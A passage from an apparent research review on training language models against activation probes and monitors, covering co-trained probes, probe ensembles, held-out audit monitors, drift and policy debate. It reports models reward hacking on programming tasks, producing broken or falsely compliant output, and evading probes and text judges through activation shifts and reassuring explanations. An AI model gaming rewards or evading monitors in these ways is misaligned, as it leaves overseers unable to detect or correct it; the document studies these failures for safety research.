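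The models had also become more accepting of the trick, with the share of responses endorsing it rising from 10–40% to 45–65%. They may have stopped representing it as deceptive, in which case refitting the probe on old examples of lying wouldn't help, however often the operator did it.

#### Reading the co-trained probe's own alarms

Silence from a co-trained probe is weak evidence of improvement, because the loss trains the network to keep it silent.

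An updated probe's scores are also hard to compare over time, because each score comes from a different version of the probe. If the score falls between step 20 and step 30, either the network or the probe could have changed. The probe's effect can be large: Jayabahu found that refitted probes gave very different results on a network whose weights hadn't changed. Libon and colleagues could tell that behaviour had improved because a separate language model judged the answers.

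### What the networks wrote instead

The networks mostly didn't learn to refuse. At the selected checkpoints, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests. Some responses redirected the request, as with the bomb recipe. Others only looked compliant, such as a program for secretly mining cryptocurrency that called nonexistent functions. A large share, particularly on Mistral, were disrupted text. For example, one response to a request for help posting fake reviews just counted upwards from 1.

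Such answers score as harmless because nobody could use them, so part of the drop in harmfulness comes from broken output rather than better judgement. The problem was specific to harmful requests, since the models kept most of their general ability and refused at most 6% of safe prompts that sounded harmful. In the honesty experiment, answers stayed coherent and relevant.

The new behaviour withstood some attacks. Libon and colleagues forced the models to begin their answers with a phrase agreeing to help, which makes a model more likely to comply. With an updated linear probe, harmfulness under this attack was 0.03 on Mistral and 0.14 on Llama, down from 0.77 and 0.72. An attack designed to exploit the probe training, which this one was not, might be more effective.

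Further training undid the behaviour. After Llama had trained against 16 updated probes, fine-tuning it on just 400 harmless conversations raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning left the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost unchanged, at 0.12. Anyone who trains a model further after co-training therefore has to retest its behaviour, even if the probe can still be refitted.

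### Training the network to be easier to read

Co-training can also be cooperative, so that the network learns to help the probe. In this version, the researchers supply labelled text, and both the network and the probe train to predict the labels. If y is 1 for a bad token and 0 for a good one, and p is the probability that a linear probe assigns to "bad", an update pushes the activation in the direction

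(y − p)w.

The cooperative loss moves bad tokens towards the alarm side and good tokens away from it, so hiding a bad token increases the loss. The harmfulness penalty instead pushes every token towards the benign side until its score reaches −1.

Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) used this method in *RAGognizer* to detect hallucinations in models that answer questions from supplied documents. They attached a small non-linear classifier to a middle layer and trained it together with a LoRA adapter, giving equal weight to predicting the text and detecting hallucinated tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the AUROC for separating hallucinated tokens from the rest rose from 0.789 to 0.896. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone did not produce a similar improvement.

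The model's hallucination rate also fell from 57% to 13%, even though the detection loss only trained it to make hallucinations recognisable. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the model recognising when the documents didn't contain the answer. They lacked the answer to half the questions, and the trained model declined to answer 45% of them.

The gain was smaller in a much larger model. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained adapters together with a linear probe that detects invented names, dates and citations. On Llama-3.3-70B, this raised the probe's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.90. An additional loss term limited how much the adapters changed the model's ordinary behaviour.

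Cooperative training can make a probe more accurate but narrower. In an informal experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned to make deception easier for a probe to read. The probe got better at detecting deception in new role-playing examples like those used in training, but worse at detecting deception that arose in other ways. Apparently, the network had learned to represent one kind of deception more clearly and the features shared by different kinds less clearly.

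Dingeto warns against training objectives that reward a network for making its internal state resemble the probe's reconstruction of that state. The network can satisfy such an objective by removing whatever the probe can't recover, which makes the probe appear to read the whole state.

These hallucination detectors depend on labels that someone can check against documents or the web. Deception is harder to label because the label depends on what the network believes. The published gains were also measured at the end of joint training, so it is unknown how long they would last if the network then trained on something else.

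### Should developers train on monitors at all?

In March 2025 the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output. Training on a tool that shows how the model reached that output would teach the model to defeat the tool, and developers would then be unable to detect misbehaviour when they most need to.

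Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with this for the straightforward training of language models, but makes an exception for a hypothetical system that stores beliefs and desires separately. A tool could read the beliefs and supply a reward that changes only the desires, so the reward wouldn't directly teach the system to hide its beliefs. Byrnes concedes that the reward could still reinforce an undetectable form of deception that arose by chance.

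Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends research on the technique but takes no position on whether using it in the most capable models would do more good than harm. Nanda argues that all training optimises an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that experiments are needed to establish whether internal measures are more dangerous than others. Using internals may also make some goals easier to specify, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model knowing it is being watched.

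A reply to Nanda's post objects that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. A company that finds such training useful may adopt it unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, and may then have no uncompromised detector left to check whether it does.

Nanda was more worried about regularly refitted probes than about frozen ones. If a network trains against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one afterward. But a network that trains against one new probe after another might develop representations that no probe can easily read. Nanda still expected refitting to make the training more effective.

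The harmfulness experiments confirm that refitting the probe is more effective than keeping it frozen, and that a new probe works after training against a frozen one. They show no general loss of readability from refitting, although later layers were weaker in some runs. But the experiments lasted only 50 updates of 16 answers each (800 answers in total), whereas Ustaomeroglu and Qu's reinforcement-learning runs lasted 720 updates. Nanda's prediction is about the eventual effect of repeated refitting, so it remains open, particularly for models with more than 14 billion parameters.

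Mowshowitz's rule is too broad if it means that training on a monitor always destroys it. Training only on outputs does not guarantee that a network stays readable, either. Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B on preferences from either a probe or a classifier that saw only text. A new toxicity probe had an AUROC of 0.926 on the probe-trained model and 0.770 on the classifier-trained model. The comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on a single noisy run and the classifier-trained model produced fewer toxic responses for a probe to learn from.

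The warning does hold for gradients through a frozen probe, where the penalty vanished but most of the harm remained. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* proposes a narrower rule that lets developers train on an internal measure if they hold out other measures that are unlikely to fail along with it. This condition is sensible for co-trained probes, because the evidence that such probes can reduce deception without hiding it comes from one model trained for at most 30 steps. That is too little evidence to justify using a co-trained probe as the only monitor.

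## Do several probes protect better than one?

Several probes protect better than one only to the extent that they miss different cases. Suppose each of three probes misses 10% of harmful answers. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same answer only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001), but if they miss exactly the same answers, the three together still miss 10%.

Real probes fall between these extremes. If two probes miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the harmful answers, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both probes miss a share

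m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)].

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this overlap for probes that judge whether a statement is true. They fitted probes to 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and counted how often the probes on two models accepted the same false statement. For probes that use the direction from the average activation on false statements to the average on true ones, the correlation ρ averaged 0.28. At that correlation, two probes that each miss 10% of cases would both miss 3.5% of them, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

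A third probe may add little. The 3.5% overlap would also arise if every probe missed the same 3% of cases and their misses on the other cases were independent. A third probe would then reduce the joint misses only to 3.1%, and no number of probes could get them below 3%.

Making the members more different doesn't always help much either. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, ρ fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With probes fitted by logistic regression, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The product m₁m₂ matters about as much as the correlation, so a partner's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its greater independence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) that measures of diversity predict an ensemble's accuracy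 only imperfectly.

### Any, majority or average

An ensemble also needs a rule for turning several scores into one alarm. The table compares three rules for three probes with independent errors and bell-shaped scores. Each probe alone misses 10% of harmful answers and flags 1% of benign ones. The last column shows the miss rate after the operator resets the thresholds so that the whole ensemble flags 1% of benign answers.

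| Rule | Missed | False positives | Missed at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe alone | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Alarm if any probe fires | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Alarm if at least two fire | 2.8% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Alarm if the average score is high | 1.3% | 0.003% | 0.004% |

Averaging looks best here because the probes' errors are independent and cancel out, and almost all of its advantage depends on that independence. If the three scores had a correlation of 0.9 within each class, averaging would still miss 8% of harmful answers at a 1% false positive rate.

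Averaging also works poorly when the probes specialise. Suppose one probe detects false statements, another omissions and a third flattery, and the threshold is 1. A deceptive omission might score −1, 4 and −1. The average is 0.67, so averaging misses the omission, but the "any" rule catches it because the second probe exceeds the threshold.

The "any" rule is more vulnerable to drift than the majority rule. If an update raises one probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%, as in Shire and Kim's worst case, the ensemble's rate rises to at least 15% under the "any" rule. Under the majority rule, with two other probes still at 1%, it would be about 0.3%.

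*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) averages linear probes from up to six layers to detect deception. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses the "any" rule. Its fitting method encourages probes to specialise, because every probe has to classify every benign token as benign, but only one probe has to flag each harmful token.

### Why probes on the same network fail together

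Probes fitted to the same examples at the same layer share the gaps and labelling mistakes in that data. Wehner and Fritz, for example, used one text classifier to label the data for all ten of their toxicity probes. If the classifier consistently labels some kind of insult as harmless, adding an eleventh probe trained on its labels won't correct the error.

Giving each probe a different random sample barely helps. When Gorbett and colleagues refitted their pairs on separate halves of the training data, ρ fell by 0.04 for logistic probes and didn't fall for the others. The rate of joint errors didn't change.

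Probes can point in very different directions and still give nearly the same scores. Wehner and Fritz suggest that their probes are less likely to fail together because the weight vectors have an average cosine of only 0.25. But two probes with weights (1, 0.775) and (1, −0.775) also have a cosine of 0.25. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the axes are uncorrelated, the two scores have a correlation of 0.99, because the probes differ only along the second axis, where activations hardly vary. If training moves every activation by −10 along the first axis, both scores fall by 10.

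Duan's benchmark suggests that probes at the same layer go stale together. Failures clustered in particular combinations of monitor and layer, and these were largely the same under different kinds of fine-tuning. Of the combinations that had a big drop under either LoRA or QLoRA, about three-quarters had one under both.

Reading different layers offers more protection, at least when the monitor's score only changes the reward. Wong and colleagues penalised Qwen3-4B using a probe at layer 22 of 36, and tracked four other probes fitted to the same data. Scores on identical text fell substantially at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18. They didn't fall at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. But when gradients pass through the probe, the damage can spread to most layers, as it did in Fel and colleagues' experiments.

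The design of the probe can also matter. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues found that probes reading the last token or an average over all tokens were very sensitive to answer length, and the network evaded them as its answers grew longer. A probe that learns which tokens to weight was more robust. An ensemble of only averaging probes would have shared the weakness, no matter how varied its training data was.

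### Training against several probes

Averaging linear probes at one layer gives no extra protection against a network that can change its activations, because the average is itself a linear probe:

(1/K) Σ (w_k·h + b_k) = w̄·h + b̄,

where K is the number of probes and w̄ and b̄ are the averages of their weights and offsets. The network can evade all K at once by moving its activations along −w̄, just as it would evade a single probe.

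The "any" rule makes evasion harder, because every score has to fall below its threshold. But one direction can still lower them all. For K weight vectors of equal length, with a cosine of c between each pair, moving along −w̄ lowers each score

√[(1 + (K − 1)c)/K]

times as fast as moving directly against that probe. With ten probes and a cosine of 0.25, this is 0.57, so the network has to move its activations 1.75 times as far as it would to evade one probe. Even an unlimited number of such probes would only double the distance.

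This fits Libon and colleagues' experiments with frozen probes, in which sixteen non-linear probes left the networks slightly more harmful than one linear probe did.

#### Ten toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz tested ensembles directly, using their ten probes at layer 20 of Gemma-3-1B. They trained the model in two ways, then measured AUROC for the probes they had trained against, two other probes fitted before that training, and two probes refitted after it.

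In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments and added a penalty whose gradient passed through the frozen probes. When they had ten probes, they cycled through them, using one at a time. In the second experiment, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and DPO trained it to prefer the response with the lowest toxicity score to the one with the highest. With ten probes, they averaged the probes' probabilities to get this score.

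| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, other old probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
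| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic responses 22–23% of the time. In both experiments, ten probes did not reduce toxicity more than one probe did. With only 100 test prompts, the difference between 14% and 15% is a single response.

Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when an operator can refit the probes. The fine-tuning results support this. Training against one probe lowered its AUROC to 0.942, and refitting raised it to 0.973. Networks trained against ten probes ended up no easier to read than those trained against one.

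The DPO results fit the conclusion less well. Old probes had an AUROC of 0.994 on the model trained with ten probes and 0.938 on the model trained with one, and refitting the probes didn't eliminate the difference. After training with the text classifier, refitted probes did worse than the old ones. But each result comes from a single noisy run, so the apparent advantage of ten probes may not be real.

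#### From one probe to 64

Adding probes also made little difference when Libon and colleagues updated them after every training step. They trained Mistral-7B against 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 non-linear probes and compared harmfulness with general ability at each checkpoint. The trade-off was nearly the same for every number of probes, and only 64 did slightly better. A single linear probe gave comparable results.

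Their comparison of one linear probe with 16 non-linear ones looks more favourable to ensembles, because both models ended up less harmful with 16. The Llama trained against 16 probes also resisted attacks better. When an attacker searched for a string of tokens that would make it comply, its harmfulness was 0.07, compared with 0.13 for the single-probe version.

But this comparison changes the type of probe as well as the number, and the sweep suggests that the number mattered little. The Llama result also reversed when the researchers refitted the probes from scratch after each step. Training against the 16-probe detector made new linear probes slightly worse, with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the original models, while training against one linear probe changed it by at most 0.01.

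The best evidence for using several probes comes from the honesty experiment, where both detectors were linear. The network gave 12 more honest answers out of 100 with a set of probes at each layer than with one probe per layer, though each setup was run only once.

### Errors without a pattern

During reinforcement learning, a pattern in a monitor's errors can matter more than the number of errors. Wong and colleagues showed this with simulated monitors on their programming tasks. They randomly flipped a share of the correct labels for the answers to produce monitors that were 90%, 70% or 50% accurate.

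The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat the real ones at both suppressing hacking and preserving the model's ability to solve problems. Yet before training, the real probe was 76% accurate and the language-model judge was 86% accurate.

A network can learn to exploit a real monitor's errors because the monitor keeps missing the same kinds of hack. If its errors were random, a hack that escaped detection once would be no more likely to escape again, so the network would have no pattern to exploit.

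Most runs with the real monitors ended in hacking, which makes the 70% result less impressive. Wong and colleagues calculate that with the 90% monitor, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The same calculation for the 70% monitor gives 1.4 for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so hacking would still have earned more.

Nobody can build these simulated monitors for real use, because they require the correct labels. Adding probes to a real ensemble doesn't make its errors random. Under the "any" rule, a larger ensemble misses fewer kinds of hack, but it still misses the remaining kinds every time, and the network may learn them.

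Even quite different monitors can share a weakness. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one language-model judge, three judges from other developers also became less accurate.

### Disagreement as a sign of drift

An operator could also use an ensemble to look for drift. They would record how often the probes disagree on a stored set of texts, then run the same texts through the network after each update. A rise in disagreement would show that the activations had changed in a way that affects the probes differently. The check needs no labels, and because the texts stay the same, the rise can't be due to a change in what users are asking.

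The two probes with weights (1, 0.775) and (1, −0.775) show why disagreement between probes is a weak check for drift. If training moves every activation by −10 along the first axis, both scores fall by one standard deviation, which could prevent an alarm. The gap between the scores stays the same, so the check would miss this harmful drift. If training instead moves every activation by 2 along the second axis, neither score changes much relative to its usual spread, so the drift is nearly harmless. But the gap shifts by two of its own standard deviations, so the check would flag it.

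No published experiment appears to have tested disagreement between probes as a drift alarm. Duan's benchmark would suit such a test because it has five probes at every layer before and after each update. The closest evidence comes from Gorbett and colleagues' experiments on models that were not changing, where the second probe disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. Until someone tests the alarm on a changing network, a rise in disagreement is a good reason to run a labelled check, but labelled checks are still needed when the probes continue to agree.

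### When is an ensemble worth its cost?

Running extra linear probes takes almost no compute. The main drawbacks are extra false alarms and the work of setting and re-checking a threshold for each probe.

Extra probes are easiest to justify when each covers something the others don't, such as a different form of deception with its own labelled examples. Probes at widely separated layers are also worth having, because they add little overhead and drift at one layer may not reach the others. Fitting ten copies of a probe to random samples of one dataset is mostly a waste.

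On a fixed network, one better probe may catch more cases than several similar ones. Gorbett and colleagues took statements that two simple probes had both accepted and tried to pick out the false ones. A classifier trained specifically to find these shared errors had an AUROC of 0.82, while ordinary truth probes fitted by logistic regression reached 0.90.

When a network trains against its monitors, there is much stronger evidence for updating one probe than for adding frozen ones. In Libon and colleagues' experiments, updating a single linear probe sharply reduced harmfulness, while replacing one frozen probe with 16 didn't reduce it at all.

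## What can a monitor kept out of training tell us?

A held-out monitor can help show whether a network has improved or has only learned to satisfy the monitors it trained against, because training never rewarded the network for satisfying the held-out one. This holds only if developers don't let the held-out monitor's score influence any decision that shapes the network.

### What keeping a monitor out requires

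To keep a monitor out of training, developers must block gradients from its score and keep the score out of the reward and the filtering of training data. They also must not use the score to choose a checkpoint, decide when to stop, or set hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). These last conditions are easy to break because no code has to connect the monitor to the network. If a developer tries three learning rates and keeps the model with the fewest deception alarms, the deception monitor has become part of training. The same is true if alarms on one model lead the developer to change the training data for the next.

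A frozen monitor is still part of training if its score is used to update the network. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) keeps all its monitors' parameters fixed, but uses a linear probe's score in both the loss and the reward. A language model also judges the reasoning and code, but its judgments aren't used in training, so only this judge is held out.

### Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints

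Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, each of which deceives users in 10% of its answers, and uses the monitor to estimate each one's rate from a separate sample of 200 answers. Even if the monitor makes no mistakes, chance spreads the estimates around 10% with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 estimates is typically about 1.9 standard deviations below the average. If the developer picks the checkpoint with that estimate, it will seem to deceive users in only about 6% of its answers, although its real rate is 10%.

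A new sample would correct this error because luck doesn't carry over, but a monitor's blind spots persist across samples. Suppose the true deception rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the monitor's estimates have errors with the same standard deviation because it detects some checkpoints' lies less well than others'. If the errors are independent of the true rates, the checkpoint with the lowest estimate scores about 4.7% but deceives in about 7.4% of its answers. Half of the apparent improvement is real, and the other half comes from choosing a checkpoint whose lies the monitor tends to miss. Scoring more answers with the same monitor wouldn't show how much of the improvement is real.

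In general, if the true rates have standard deviation *a* and the monitor's errors have standard deviation *e*, the real share of the apparent improvement is

a²/(a² + e²).

Selection is still a much weaker pressure than a reward. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information about the monitor. Wong and colleagues' programming runs had 400 training steps with 256 answers each, so a monitor that gave a yes-or-no verdict on every answer could convey more than 100,000 bits.

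### How a reused test set wears out

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that repeatedly consulting a test set can spoil it even when no algorithm trains on it. A test gives a valid estimate because the developer chose the model without looking at the test data. Once the developer sees a result and picks the next model in response, the choice is no longer independent of that data. Statisticians can correct for testing many models if the list is fixed in advance, but the usual corrections don't cover a list that grows in response to earlier results. Using the test set to tune hyperparameters or decide when to stop training creates this problem.

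One of their arguments limits the damage by counting bits. Suppose a test on fresh data misleads the developer with probability at most β. If everything the developer has learned from earlier tests fits into k bits, those results could have led to at most 2^k different next models. The probability that the test misleads about the next one is therefore at most

2^k β.

For example, an operator might keep 500 deceptive texts out of training and measure the share that a probe catches at each checkpoint. On the first use, the probability that this share exceeds the true detection rate by 10 points or more is at most e^(−10), or about 0.005%. After ten pass-or-fail reports, the bound is 1,024 times as high, about 5%. After 15, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. An AUROC reported to three decimal places can take about 1,000 values, so one such report uses about as many bits as ten pass-or-fail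 answers. The real error would usually be smaller than this worst-case bound allows, but auditors should report as little as they can because each report weakens the guarantee.

Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst asks whether a result found on a separate dataset also holds on the held-out data. If the two agree closely, the algorithm reports only that they agree. If they disagree, it returns a figure with carefully chosen noise added. With n independent examples, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of results that fail to carry over grows no faster than n².

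Each failure reveals something about the held-out data, so the number of failures is limited. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a different mechanism for researchers to confirm hypotheses before publication, after developing them on other data. A held-out monitor is similarly suited to testing a model that developers are ready to release, while other monitors guide development.

These methods limit errors due to chance by keeping the average result on the stored examples close to the average in the population those examples came from. They don't protect against systematic errors in the probe. A probe that misses lies by omission, for example, will miss them in both the stored examples and the population. The guarantees also assume independent examples from a fixed population, but a network's outputs keep changing as it trains.

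### Acting on an alarm

A held-out monitor is useful only if developers act on its results, and some responses preserve its value better than others. Suppose half of all training runs produce a deceptive model, and the monitor flags 90% of those and no honest ones. A developer discards each flagged model and repeats the same training method with a new random seed until a model passes. Out of 100 models, 50 honest ones and five deceptive ones would pass, so the released model has a 9% chance of being deceptive, down from 50%. Because the training method stays the same, discarding models doesn't make the next one better at evading the monitor.

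The danger grows if the developer keeps changing the method after each alarm until the alarms stop. This might lead to a method that produces honest models, or to one that produces deceptive models the monitor misses. If half of 100 models are still deceptive but the monitor now catches only 20% of those, 40 of the 90 models that pass are deceptive, or 44%.

A safer response is to investigate what caused the alarm. If a flaw in the scoring turns out to have rewarded deception, developers can fix it and check the result with other evidence. If they have adjusted training several times to stop a monitor's alarms, they should treat that monitor as a training monitor and use a different one for the final audit.

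### Keeping a held-out probe up to date

A held-out probe becomes outdated as the network changes, like any other frozen probe, but refitting it doesn't break the conditions above. Reading a checkpoint's activations doesn't change the checkpoint, so the monitor can use any information from the network. Information starts to leak into training when the monitor's results reach the people or code that train the network.

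The training team can hand a checkpoint to a separate audit team. The auditors run their own labelled texts through it, fit a probe on one part of the data, set the threshold on another and measure detection on a third. They then report only the results both teams agreed in advance to share, such as whether the model passed.

The auditors also need fixed rules for their own choices, or they could try different layers until a checkpoint passed. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) uses such a rule to choose a layer without using the test data. It sets aside 20% of each probe's training data to compare layers, and among those within 0.005 of the best score it picks the one closest to the middle of the network. Similarly, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), which trains models to write reasoning that is easier to monitor, chose a training setting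 from measurements over the last 100 training steps, before evaluating anything on its 192 held-out programming problems.

The held-out probe also needs separate labels, so that it doesn't share the training monitor's labelling mistakes. Different people can label the probe's data, or the auditors can use another method, such as running code that the first labeller only read.

Software can check whether the datasets overlap. *MechAudit-40* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, separated its data into three stages and set the test groups before scoring. It compared identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data) across the groups and found no overlap in 310 test splits. A hash normally matches only exact copies, so auditors would have to look for paraphrases separately.

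The training code should have no access to the held-out probe's weights, texts or scores, and a log should record each time anyone consults them. Outside staff can help maintain this separation. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims, and reports that a first pilot with OpenAI has been announced. The proposal covers a developer's whole monitoring system, which often relies on the developer's own language models, but such evaluators could also keep a probe and its labels away from the training team.

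### Can a monitor fail if training never used it?

Keeping a monitor out removes the pressure aimed directly at it, but the network can still learn something that defeats it. Wong and colleagues found this in three programming runs that penalised answers flagged by a language-model judge. They also tested three judges that had played no part in those runs:

| Judge | Role in training | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
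|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Supplied the penalty | 43% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 34% | 19–50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 33% | 14–51% |
| GLM 5.1 | None | 30% | 12–48% |

The held-out judges clearly got worse. Their intervals all include 43%, so the experiment doesn't establish that holding a judge out protected it at all.

A judge's accuracy can fall just because hacks make up a larger share of the answers. A judge that catches 77% of hacks and clears 95% of honest answers is 86% accurate on an equal mix of the two, but 77% accurate when every answer is a hack. That drop is only 9 points, so the change in mix probably explains only a small part of the losses.

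Changes in the network's answers may explain another part of the fall. In runs without a monitor, 5% of hacks had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 29% in runs with a judge. The share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features made hacks slightly harder for the judge to detect, but the correlations were only about 0.03 in size, so neither explains much of the fall by itself. Any judge that accepts a reassuring explanation without checking it would have the same weakness.

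Wong and colleagues caution that the judges may have been too weak or poorly prompted. All four used the same prompt, which may have made their errors more alike. In separate runs where each judge supplied the penalty, more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy.

#### Does the result carry over to probes?

The judges read only text and their weights never changed, so the network must have fooled them through what it wrote. A held-out probe would process the same text, so it could fail the same way if it relied on wording. It could also fail through drift, which doesn't affect a separate judge. But an explanation that fools a judge might leave the probe's signal intact, particularly if the network still represents the answer as a cheat.

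Experiments described earlier gave mixed results. Wehner and Fritz's two held-out toxicity probes stayed accurate while the model trained against other probes, though only in single runs. But the general deception probes in *The Obfuscation Atlas* missed hardcoded answers after ordinary reinforcement learning, so a probe can fail even when no monitor influences training.

Wong and colleagues found that some layers drifted little during training against a probe. This doesn't settle whether a monitor kept out of training stays valid, because they measured drift on identical text, which excludes the changes in wording that defeated the held-out judges.

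The best protection is to hold out a monitor that is likely to fail for different reasons from the one used in training. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also recommends this. If developers train against a judge that reads text, a probe is probably better for the audit than a second judge with the same prompt.

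### Using a new probe as the audit

A probe fitted after training matches the network's current activations, and the network can't have been optimised against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* argues that such probes allow an independent audit even after a network has trained against other probes, because new probes worked almost as well on those networks as on the original models.

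Those new probes were not fully independent of the training probes. The researchers fitted both to the same data and tested the new ones on 250 further examples per class from the same distribution, so any kind of harm missing from that data would be missing from both the training and the audit. The test is also too small to detect slight losses, because an AUROC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.016 with 250 independent examples per class.

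A high AUROC is weak evidence of how the network behaves, because the original models had almost the same AUROC and readily answered harmful requests. Auditors therefore also have to run the probe on the network's own answers, with an alarm threshold, and compare the alarms with labels for at least some of those answers.

The probe might also have learned the wrong distinction. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* tests probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. The median AUROC over six models was 0.99 in the standard evaluation, but fell to 0.87 when the researchers compared each attack with a matched conversation without the attack. The probes had partly learned to recognise the surrounding conversation, which the standard evaluation did not reveal. Adding matched clean examples to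 the training data raised the AUROC on the matched comparison to 0.98 in applications the probes had seen during training.

### What developers and institutes say

Developers want internal monitors partly because they expect newer models' text to reveal less about their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on work that can help with safety soon, including white-box monitoring, which reads a model's activations. Lindsey cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

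Lindsey wants to catch misaligned behaviour during training as well as after release. A monitor can run during training and still be held out, but only if developers meet the conditions above, which means they can't use its alarms to filter data or choose among runs.

Anthropic has already used internal evidence in a pre-release audit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these findings with independent methods, which is sensible because the training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

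UK AISI has similar concerns about relying on text. Developers now commonly use a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests, some faster than it expected. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work.

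The institute's clearest advice on keeping monitors out of training is in *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. Taylor summarises the advice as that developers should not train on the most informative and fragile sources of monitoring evidence. According to the report, written reasoning is currently the most informative source, and white-box methods are a promising backstop but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Some companies have nonetheless begun to use linear probes in production.

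The industry's position is less firm, at least for written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls being able to read a model's reasoning valuable and fragile, but accepts that future research may favour training that reasoning directly, even if this makes it harder to monitor. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, so its advice to keep monitors out of training remains voluntary.

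## What labelled data does each arrangement need?

Refitting a probe always requires new activations, but often no new labels. Once a reader has marked an answer as harmful, that label stays correct however the monitored network changes. The operator can therefore keep the labelled answers as text, run them through the new checkpoint, and fit a probe to the new activations with the old labels. In the harmfulness experiments of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, every refit reused the same 1,500 labelled answers. Running 1,500 answers through the network takes little compute compared with training, since Wong and colleagues' programming runs generated that many every six steps.

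Retraining a probe for a new model may not require new labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) fitted probes for 20 models to the same six sets of labelled text, although they write that such retraining does require new labels.

An operator needs new labels when the label depends on the network as well as the text. For example, a label for a lie can become wrong if training changes the network's beliefs. Labels for a probe that predicts whether the network will answer a question correctly can also become wrong, although a program can often grade the new answers. Labels for harmful instructions, leaked personal details or overwritten tests depend only on the text, so they stay correct as the network trains.

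### When the stored texts no longer cover the behaviour

Refitting a probe on old texts can't train it to detect behaviour that those texts don't contain. Wong and colleagues' biography probe caught 68% of invented material in its own dataset but about 30% during training. Drift may explain some of that gap, and refitting on the same texts could fix that part, but fixing the rest would require new examples.

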